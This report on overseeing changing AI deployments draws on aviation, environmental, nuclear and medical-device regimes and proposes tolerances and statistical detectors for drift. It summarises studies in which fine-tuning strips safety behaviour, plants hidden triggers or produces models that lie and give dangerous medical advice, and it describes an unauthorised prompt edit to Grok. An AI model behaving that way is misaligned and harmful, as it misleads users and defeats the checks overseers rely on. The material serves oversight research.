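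The IAEA responded by asking for much more information. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, a country also declares its uranium mines, its relevant research, its manufacture of sensitive equipment and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and can take environmental samples. The agency compares what it learns with satellite images and other outside information.

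The IAEA reduces routine inspections in a country only if, in this wider check, it finds no sign that the country has diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It can then apply what it calls integrated safeguards. These allow it, for example, to extend its target for detecting a diversion of spent reactor fuel from the usual three months to a year. Some of the remaining inspections are random and at short notice. The IAEA reviews its conclusion about the country every year.

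South Korea's experience suggests that it is worthwhile to ask for more information before reducing inspections. Its Additional Protocol, which required it to tell the IAEA more about its nuclear activities, took effect in February 2004. That August, it disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the agency. South Korea moved to integrated safeguards, which involved fewer routine inspections, about four years later, so the IAEA had time to investigate first.

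No country is publicly known to have built a nuclear weapon under integrated safeguards. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on whether inspectors would have found a hidden programme. The system also relies on countries' continued consent. Iran, which never qualified for integrated safeguards, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and the IAEA lost access it had been using.

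Nuclear material is much easier to track than an AI system because it has weight, leaves traces, and takes time to turn into a weapon. The IAEA bases its detection targets on roughly how long this takes, which is why it can wait longer to check spent fuel than separated plutonium. The patient-advice firm could replace its model overnight, so an overseer that copied the longer inspection intervals without the reasoning behind them could leave patients exposed to an unchecked model for months.

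### The Pre-Cert pilot

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot called Pre-Cert for medical software, which manufacturers can update after it reaches patients. The pilot was meant to shift some scrutiny from individual products to the companies that made them. A company that showed it developed, tested and maintained software well would get a lighter review, and would then monitor how its products performed in use.

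During the pilot, the FDA reviewed every product through the ordinary procedure, and staff compared the result with a mock application that relied on the company appraisal. This protected patients while the agency tested the idea, but it meant nobody could observe how companies behaved under lighter review.

Citeline's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap For SaMDs* reports that, in an early update, regulators thought evaluating a company could be enough to let its software onto the market. But in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA concluded that company appraisals could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for every moderate-risk device. These reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. The agency could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which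 a company appraisal would be enough.

The FDA did find company appraisals useful for information that applies to several products, such as how a firm controls changes. It learned more from measurements of whether a process worked than from the written procedure. Staff collected 250 possible measures and indicators, including complaints, defects, the results of retesting after an update, and how often a company had to reverse an update. An overseer could ask the patient-advice firm for most of these. Short summaries were less helpful, and for reviewers who had not seen the appraisals, they raised more questions than they answered.

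The law severely limited the pilot. It had only nine participants because an agency needs special approval to put the same questions to ten or more. The FDA could not require participants to provide extra information, and what they volunteered was hard to compare. The agency also had to use a review route open to few products, and any special conditions it set there would have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. It concluded that the approach was impractical without new legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* notes that an expert had warned the agency about this early on.

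Pre-Cert therefore ended without establishing whether well-run companies reliably make safe software. An AI provider would face fewer of these obstacles because it can require disclosure in its contract. It would still have to check what a general appraisal can't reveal, such as whether this month's model holds dosing advice for a clinician to review.

### Differences between the cases

| Case | Who employed the inspectors | Information from outside the company or country | Power to restore checks |
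|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Boeing for delegated work, the FAA for the rest | Too little about MCAS before the first crash | The FAA could take tasks back, and did so after the crashes |
| Performance Track | The EPA and the states | State inspections and a compliance database | The EPA could remove members, but by August 2006 had removed none for violations |
| Integrated safeguards | The IAEA | Environmental samples, satellite images and other outside sources | The IAEA can increase routine inspections, but wider access needs the country's consent |
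| Pre-Cert | The FDA | Ordinary product reviews, which relied heavily on company data | Not needed, because ordinary reviews continued |

Boeing's case supports using inspectors whose pay and careers don't depend on the company they inspect. But Performance Track went wrong even though its inspectors worked for the government. One of the programme's internal goals was to attract more applicants, and when the compliance database showed a violation, its staff investigated whether the entry was wrong themselves instead of asking the member to prove it. The EPA Office of Inspector General criticised this. AI providers have a stronger version of the same conflict of interest, because they lose revenue when they remove a customer.

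Outside information seems to matter at least as much, provided that someone acts on it. The EPA already had data showing which members were weakest, while the FAA had the power to intervene but an incomplete picture of the software. The IAEA's sequence is the most useful one to copy. Before cutting its sample from 100 answers a day to 10, the patient-advice firm's overseer could secure a log of every model change, access to the clinicians' approval records and the right to make unannounced checks, all of which would remain in force afterwards. The firm would also have to believe that the overseer might restore full inspection, since otherwise it would have little to lose.

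None of the four cases closely matches an AI deployer whose product can change overnight. Factories and stocks of nuclear material are the most distant comparisons because they change slowly and leave physical evidence, though Performance Track's admission process was much like those AI providers use now. Aircraft also take a long time to build, but the MCAS change is a close parallel because the software changed after the regulator had formed its view of it. Pre-Cert dealt with the most similar product, and the FDA has since gained a narrower power to approve planned changes in advance.

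## How systems drift and how much deviation is tolerated

If the patient-advice firm's system tells one patient to double a dose without a clinician's review, that is a breach. If the firm retrains its model and the overseer reviews and accepts the new version, that is an approved change. Drift shows up only over time, for example when unreviewed recommendations rise from 5 a day to 9 over six months.

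Each of these can happen without the others. A firm with a limit of 10 breaches a day is drifting if it goes from 5 to 9, even though it is still under the limit, but not if it stays at 5. An approved change can cause drift if the reviewers tested the wrong questions. An unapproved change that halves breaches is not drift, but the overseer would still want to know about it, because the same gap in the firm's procedures could let a harmful change through.

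### Fine-tuning on harmful and ordinary data

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, so that it imitates examples the deployer supplies. This can also change its answers on subjects the examples don't cover. Early evidence came from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which reports tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, two models now long out of date. The researchers collected 330 requests that the providers' usage policies prohibited, 30 in each of 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to score the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

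| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples that teach the model to be an "absolutely obedient agent" | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset used a different system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The obedience examples contained nothing toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them, so an overseer who screened only the training data would have approved them.

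The results for Alpaca and Dolly are the worrying ones for an honest deployer, because a firm might use data like this without considering the risk. Mixing 250 to 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca helped only partly, leaving GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate between 20% and 22%. Safety declined more consistently in malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than in other categories, so an average over all eleven would have understated the change in those four.

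More recent work finds smaller effects, though on different models and tests. *SafeGene* (2026) fine-tuned models from five families for ordinary tasks, and the average success rate of harmful prompts rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested general models and fine-tuned versions of them on high-risk medical questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unsafe responses rose from 20.7% to 26.9%. A medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was only slightly worse than the original, with 4.8% unsafe responses, so the training recipe seems to matter as well as the subject. The paper also warns that fine-tuning can make unsafe answers more specific and confident, which makes wrong dosing advice more dangerous.

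None of these percentages gives a breach rate for the patient-advice firm, because they measure how models respond to harmful or risky questions, and most of the firm's patients ask ordinary ones.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and no warning about it. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell to 47.4%.

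They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither dataset produced the effect, which suggested that the models were learning from the apparent intent behind the examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones. Subtle errors are also the kind most likely to survive a check of the training data, which is a problem for anyone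 fine-tuning a model for medical use. When the researchers mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. For code the figure was three quarters. They warn that smaller shares may also do damage.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that character is more likely to give such advice, and the model then adopts the character's other behaviour too. They also reversed the effect with about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%.

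Dubiński and colleagues doubt that such repairs fully remove the misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. With 20% insecure code, both models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when the researchers added an instruction to write each answer inside a Python template, which resembled the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Training on insecure code first and then on as many as 10,000 harmless examples left the same weakness. Training on the teaching-purposes data, which had looked safe in the original study, also left it, at least in GPT-4.1.

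Another of their experiments trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when someone bored on a road trip asked for ideas, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had deliberately built a model with this kind of trigger. It gave the most harmful kind of response to 4.2% of plain requests and to 63.3% of requests that ended in three secret words. Dubiński and colleagues show that a deployer could produce something similar by accident. If the patient-advice firm's training data contained bad answers about one drug, its model might pass a general safety test and misbehave mainly when a patient mentioned that drug or something like it.

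The broadest follow-up so far is a benchmark from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on questions outside the subject of the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, their measure of the shift is

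(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. Average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B are the newest of the eight models, which might mean that developers have learned to make models more resistant. Domingues and colleagues offer another explanation for Qwen3.8-27B: the fine-tuning method altered one important component in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, so the training may have had little effect. They ran each combination only once and did not test the closed models that most deployers rent from providers.

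Their more useful finding for an overseer is that a single score can hide large shifts in specific behaviours. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code data produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, yet discrimination shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Even Gemma-4-31B, which barely moved overall, had a deception shift of 0.425, which would raise a starting rate of 50% to 71%. An overseer who runs a short general test after each fine-tune could therefore miss a change in the behaviour that the agreed standard covers.

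### Edited instructions

A deployer can also change a system's behaviour without retraining it. Most products put standing instructions, called a system prompt, in front of every conversation, and anyone with access can edit them in a minute.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reproduces part of xAI's public account of the incident. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised and violated its policies and values, according to IT-Online. Whoever made it bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*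 reports. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another episode in February.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss. These are reasonable measures, though the explanation comes from xAI alone. They also did not end the trouble with prompts. xAI later reversed further prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

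xAI is both provider and deployer of Grok, so no outside overseer stood between the edit and the public. People noticed quickly because the posts were so bizarre. If an employee of the patient-advice firm added "be direct and avoid unnecessary referrals" to its prompt, the answers would read well and patients might even prefer them. The firm could commit many more breaches before anyone complained.

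### Other changes to the model and its surroundings

A deployer may save money by swapping one model for another or compressing the model it has. Compression usually means storing each parameter with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but changes it slightly. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the parameters of its Kimi models, and many companies host the models. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes users' complaints about unexpectedly poor test results. Many of the cases came from wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Further testing found widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts. Users could not tell whether the model was weak or the host was running it badly.

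New tools and data can also cause a system to drift. Suppose the patient-advice firm connects its model to patients' prescription records. The model used to give a general answer to questions such as "What is the usual dose?" Now, if the records show that the patient asking takes 20 milligrams, it may comment on that dose. It would then be giving individual advice, even though its parameters and prompt are the ones the overseer approved.

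The provider may update the underlying model without changing its name, or retire it, forcing the firm to switch to another. Even if the system stays the same, patients' questions can change. Suppose a fifth of the questions call for individual advice, and the system wrongly sends an unreviewed recommendation in 0.25% of those cases and in no others. The overall breach rate is then 0.05%. If a news story about a drug raises the share of such questions to half, the breach rate becomes 0.125%, which is over the firm's limit.

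### Tolerance for frequency, severity and distance

An overseer cannot respond to every deviation, so it needs a tolerance, which is the amount of deviation it will accept without responding. It can set a tolerance for how often breaches happen, how serious they are, or how far the system has moved from a reference model, the approved version that the overseer compares later behaviour with.

| Tolerance | What it permits | Example for the patient-advice firm | What it can miss |
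|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | A share of answers that breach the standard | At most 1 answer in 1,000 | One lethal dose counts the same as one missing AI disclosure |
| Severity | Any breach below a set level of seriousness | A missing disclosure triggers nothing; an unreviewed dose recommendation does | Thousands of minor breaches |
| Distance | A share of test questions on which the system behaves differently from the reference model | The decision to send or hold an answer may differ on 2% of questions | Whether the differences are for better or worse |

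Cloud companies already use a severity tolerance for fine-tuning. On its Azure platform, Microsoft scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a specified severity level. It then tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs such checks on all fine-tuned models. But ignoring minor breaches can mean missing a warning of serious ones. In the EPA's Performance Track programme, the factories with serious violations were all among those with the longest histories of small ones.

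The overseer can measure distance by reusing the comparison of which answers each version sends or holds. If the versions differ on 60 of 3,000 questions, the distance is 2%. Changes in either direction count equally, so both of the following cases pass a 2% tolerance. Suppose the new version sends 60 answers of individual advice that the approved version held for a clinician. If the test questions resemble real traffic, the firm now commits 200 extra breaches a day, twenty times its limit. If the new version instead holds 60 answers that the approved version sent, the firm commits no new breaches, and the clinicians have 200 more answers to read each day.

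The firm could also score perfectly on a distance test and still break its contract, because the reference model has its own breach rate. Distance is therefore most useful as a reason to look more closely, and an overseer needs the rate and severity tolerances to decide whether what it finds is acceptable.

### The point of comparison

Any tolerance for change depends on which version the overseer compares the new one with. Suppose the approved version of the firm's system has a breach rate of 0.05%, and the overseer lets each release be up to 10% worse than the last. That sounds strict. If every release uses the whole allowance, the rate after k releases is

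0.05% × 1.1^k

| Release | Breach rate | Breaches a day |
|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 0.050% | 5.0 |
| 1st | 0.055% | 5.5 |
| 4th | 0.073% | 7.3 |
| 7th | 0.097% | 9.7 |
| 8th | 0.107% | 10.7 |
| 12th | 0.157% | 15.7 |

The eighth release exceeds the contractual limit of 0.1%, although every release passed its check. With monthly releases, this takes eight months. Cutting the allowance to 5% only delays the breach until the fifteenth release.

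Each release does not have to be worse than the last, and random changes would partly cancel out. But a firm that chooses its releases by patient satisfaction may unintentionally push them in one direction, because patients tend to like direct answers about their own case.

The overseer could not enforce the 10% rule by counting breaches anyway. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 0.05% to 0.055%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million answers from each version, or 260 days of the firm's entire output. Comparing the eighth release with the originally approved version needs only about 30,000 answers from each, or three days' output, because the difference is much larger. Although each step is nearly undetectable, an overseer can detect the total change fairly easily if it still has the approved version or a good record of its answers.

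A fixed reference model therefore solves most of the problem. If no release may be more than 10% worse than the approved version, the breach rate can never pass 0.055%. But the reference gets old, and after two years of new drugs and guidelines it may give answers that no clinician would want. The overseer then has to approve a new reference, and should do so deliberately, after checking the new version against the original limit. If the latest release becomes the reference automatically, the breach rate starts to climb slowly again.

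People's judgement can shift in the same way without any formula. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was a failed joint in a booster rocket, where rubber rings were supposed to contain the hot gas. On earlier flights, engineers had found that gas was eroding the rings, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and flew again. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that by following the procedures over the years, managers had come to treat a warning sign as an expected result, and that they had not knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

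The patient-advice firm's reviewers could drift in the same way. In January they find an answer that tells a patient to skip one tablet, and they discuss it at length, though the patient was fine. By June they have seen a dozen such answers without a known injury, and they start to mark them as minor, although the written standard hasn't changed. The firm's record now looks cleaner than it is, and an overseer who samples only the firm's conclusions would see an improvement.

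This pattern looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. Engineers and clinicians accept small anomalies all the time, and most never lead to disaster. To guard against drift, the overseer could write down in advance which findings will count as serious, and occasionally give reviewers old cases to mark again. If reviewers now pass answers they previously failed, their standards have drifted.

### Three thresholds in use

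Regulators and providers have begun to publish thresholds for changed AI systems, and they measure quite different things.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to meet duties such as documenting the models and summarising their training data. A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself, and the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when this happens. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If only the original provider knows that figure, the threshold is a third of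 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

The computation used in fine-tuning almost never comes close to the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the patient-advice firm trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower fallback threshold is about 9,000 times as high. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code dataset also had 6,000 examples, and Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's safeguards with ten examples, so a threshold based on computation will miss changes like these.

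The Commission had a behavioural alternative. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's own research service and one of a series that informed the guidelines, discusses measuring the change directly, by comparing either scores across a range of abilities or answers to the same questions. It also discusses stand-ins such as computation and the amount of training data. The choice of computation is understandable, because a company can work it out before it starts and has no need to argue about which test is fair. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making only a small modification should not be unduly burdened. The threshold may work well enough as a rule about who has to file documents, but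 it does not show that anything below it is safe.

It also covers only downstream companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that anything the original provider later does to its model, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider's update can therefore change every product built on the model without legally creating a new model.

Under the Act, changing a product can also bring new duties for whoever operates it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for a use that is not high-risk, which someone then repurposes for a high-risk one. Such a change can happen without any training.

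The FDA has a more closely tailored method for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to its AI software, and the agency reviews this plan with the original application. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The plan should set out the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

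These plans do involve behaviour, because the manufacturer has to test each new version as promised. For the patient-advice firm, a plan might allow monthly retraining on new questions, provided that, in a test of 3,000 answers, the new version wrongly sends no more than the approved version did. Connecting the model to prescription records would fall outside the plan and need a fresh review. The protection is only as good as the test in the plan, and the firm would assess its own results each month. If the plan instead compared each version with the previous release and allowed a margin of extra errors, the FDA would have approved in advance a gradual rise in wrongly sent answers.

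Moonshot's checks measure most directly what a system does. With its Kimi K2.6 model, the company announced six checks for other companies that host its models, and released all except the software-writing test. One confirms that the host enforces the required settings. The others test how well the hosted model reads images, solves long mathematics problems, writes software and calls tools, which means asking another program to do something such as run a search. Moonshot says it will keep a public table of the results.

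The tool test shows how such a tolerance works. It sends a fixed set of conversations to the host and compares the points at which the hosted model calls a tool with those recorded from Moonshot's own service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes. Let P be the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The similarity score is

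2PR / (P + R)

The November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* show a similarity figure of at least 73% for the Kimi K2 Thinking model. If a host makes as many calls as Moonshot's service, a score of 73% means that about a quarter of the host's calls come at points where Moonshot's service made none. Two runs of the same model also differ, because it generates text partly at random. In that test, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 calls and its Turbo service made 1,984. Fireworks, an outside host, made 1,703, all in the correct format. That is 13% fewer than Moonshot's standard service, but a host with that shortfall could still score as high as 93%.

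Each test compares a host with Moonshot's own service, so a host can't move away from that standard one small step at a time. But the tests measure competence, so a host that ran the model perfectly could add a prompt encouraging unreviewed dosing advice and still pass every check. The tests also need a lot of computing. A full round took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Whether an outsider can detect a substituted model with less computing is a separate statistical problem.

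### The case for wide tolerance

Tight tolerances produce false alarms. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes in how they fine-tuned a model led to surprisingly large differences in its safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions about a fine-tuned model can change with the choice of test questions and the judge that marks the answers. An OpenAI customer complained in the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset that had passed the company's safety check now failed it with the same settings. OpenAI replied that it had issued an update to stop this from happening again.

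Technical faults can also look like misconduct. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer could not match Moonshot's tool-calling results on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The engineer traced part of the problem to an outdated chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. If a provider had cut off the host at the first bad score, it would have punished the host for a formatting problem.

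Fine-tuning is also supposed to change a model. In the SafeGene experiments, the fine-tuned models reached an average accuracy of 90% on the tasks their users cared about. The patient-advice firm's approved version might hold 30% of answers for a clinician when only 20% need it. A version that held only the right 20% would then differ from the approved one on a tenth of all questions. A strict distance tolerance would block this improvement, and patients would keep waiting for a clinician to check answers that didn't need checking.

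Sometimes the standard is wrong. Suppose a firm's standard requires a clinician to review any individual recommendation to stop a treatment before it is sent, and a patient writes that her throat is swelling an hour after her first tablet of a new drug. A model that immediately tells her to take no more of it and call an ambulance breaches the standard, but may save her life. An overseer that punished every deviation equally would push the firm to build a worse product.

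These are good reasons to tolerate a large distance from the reference model and to respond to one bad test score with more testing, but they are weaker reasons to tolerate breaches. If the standard is wrong about emergencies, the parties can add an exception. Quietly ignoring those breaches would leave reviewers to decide which rules still apply, which is how the shuttle engineers' expectations shifted.

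The right tolerance also depends on what happens when a system exceeds it. Suppose the overseer tests eight behaviours after every monthly release, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, a release that is no worse than before still has a 34% chance of setting off at least one alarm, and the overseer should expect about five false alarms a year. If each alarm suspends the product, that many is intolerable, and the firm will press for wider limits. If each alarm means that someone spends ten hours reading 200 extra answers, the false alarms add about 48 hours of reading a year, which is about what the routine sample of 100 answers a day takes every ten days.

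## Detecting a change from outside

An outside auditor may see only the questions that go into the patient-advice firm's system and the answers that come out, not the model's parameters or the firm's internal logs. The auditor can still watch for a rise in the share of answers that breach the standard, and can test whether the system still behaves like the reference model. Watching for breaches is slow because people have to read the answers. Testing the model can cost a few cents, but a change in the model doesn't necessarily make it worse.

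### A running score for breaches

Suppose the firm's breach rate jumps from 0.1% to 0.5%, so that patients receive 50 breaches a day instead of 10. One breach in the auditor's sample means little, because a firm at its limit produces one in every 1,000 answers. Several breaches close together mean more. The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s, turns this idea into a rule. In the form that *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives, it works as follows:

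1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After each checked answer, work out how likely that result is at the raised rate compared with the normal rate, and add the logarithm of this ratio to the score. A breach is five times as likely at 0.5% as at 0.1%, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61. A clean answer is slightly less likely at the raised rate (99.5% against 99.9%), so it subtracts 0.004.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
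4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

One breach cancels about 400 clean answers. Step 3 prevents a good record from hiding a recent change. Without it, 10,000 clean answers would cancel the next 25 breaches.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and slower detection. If the auditor wants at least γ checked answers on average before a false alarm, it can set the threshold at ln γ, which is 9.9 for γ = 20,000. Starting from zero, seven breaches within about 340 checked answers would reach that threshold. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) adds that, as false alarms become very rare, no rule that meets the same false-alarm requirement can detect the change appreciably sooner.

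The average delay before a justified alarm is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the average amount that each checked answer adds to the score after the change. With p₀ for the old breach rate and p₁ for the new one,

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

For a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, D is 0.00406, so the delay is 9.90/0.00406, or about 2,440 checked answers.

D measures how much evidence each observation supplies, and it is very small when breaches are rare. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up. Using 33 measurements of each token, it estimates D at about 3.5, so an ideal detector that accepts one false alarm per 100 tokens would need little more than one token to detect the change. A reviewer's verdict on one of the firm's answers supplies far less evidence, because almost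 every answer contains no breach at either breach rate.

The table converts the delay into days and breaches. Each row assumes a score designed for that row's rise from 0.1%, and the breach counts include the 10 a day that the contract allows.

| New breach rate | Checked answers before the alarm | 2% sampling (200 a day) | 0.2% sampling (20 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 25,600 | 128 days, 2,560 breaches | 1,280 days, 25,600 breaches |
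| 0.5% | 2,440 | 12 days, 610 breaches | 122 days, 6,100 breaches |
| 1% | 700 | 3.5 days, 350 breaches | 35 days, 3,500 breaches |

If each answer takes three minutes to read, cutting the sample from 2% to 0.2% saves the overseer nine hours a day. It also lets about 5,500 more breaches through each time the breach rate jumps to 0.5%. If that happens once every two years, the overseer saves about 1.2 hours of reading for each extra breach. That might be a reasonable trade if the breaches are missing AI disclosures, but it looks like a poor one if they are unreviewed dose advice.

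Tolerating more false alarms doesn't speed up detection much. At 20 answers a day, a false alarm every 20,000 checked answers means one every 1,000 days. An auditor willing to accept one every 100 days could lower the threshold to ln 2,000, but detection would still take 94 days.

### How rough these figures are

The delay formula is an approximation that works best when false alarms are very rare. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a review of the field, warns that the equivalent formula for a related test can give poor estimates when they are more common. The threshold is also higher than it needs to be. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains that the rule for setting it gives only a lower bound on the time to a false alarm, and that the exact relation between the threshold and that time involves equations with no simple solution.

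Numerical calculation shows that a threshold of about 3.4 is enough to give the firm roughly 20,000 checked answers between false alarms. Three breaches within about 350 answers would then raise the alarm, and detection would take about 770 checked answers. That means 4 days and 190 breaches before detection at 2% sampling, or 38 days and 1,900 breaches at 0.2%. The figure of 2,440 is therefore cautious, but cutting sampling tenfold makes detection take ten times as long with either threshold.

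Hospitals use the same kind of chart to monitor deaths after surgery. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a program that sets the chart's threshold by simulation. Its example is a hospital with one operation a day that wants to detect a doubling in the odds of death within 30 days, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. An overseer may find a yearly chance of a false alarm easier to put in a contract than an average number of checked answers.

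The auditor also has to guess the size of the rise in advance. A score designed for a jump to 0.5% tends to fall whenever the true breach rate is below about 0.25%, so a firm whose rate doubled to 0.2% could continue for a long time without triggering an alarm. Running a second score designed for smaller rises would help, but it would also produce more false alarms.

Reviewers who miss breaches slow detection further. If they recognise 60% of breaches, they observe rates of 0.06% and 0.3%, and the delay grows to about 4,070 checked answers. At 2% sampling, that takes about 20 days, during which about 1,020 breaches occur.

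A classifier that checks every answer can do better, even if it is mediocre. The classifier in the earlier example catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. If the firm's breach rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the share of answers it flags rises from 1.09% to 1.45%. Each classifier result is much weaker evidence than a human verdict, but the classifier checks 10,000 answers a day. Even if the auditor insists on at least 100 days between false alarms, they detect the change in less than three days, after about 130 breaches.

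This works only if the classifier's error rates stay constant. If patients start asking about a new drug and false flags rise from 1% to about 1.4%, the score will climb just as it would after a real increase in breaches. Someone would have to read a sample of the answers to find out which had happened. The classifier could also miss a new kind of breach entirely, and the score would then stay flat.

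### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can also check whether the model behind an interface is still the approved one. Moonshot runs similar checks on companies that host its models, but these need a lot of computing. Researchers have developed tests that need less, mainly for customers who suspect a seller has substituted a cheaper model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the reference model and the interface, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If the interface is running the reference model, answers from the two sources should be as similar to each other as answers from the same source are.

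They measured the resemblance of two answers by counting the positions at which the text was identical. The gap between the two sets is

gap = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the interface's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

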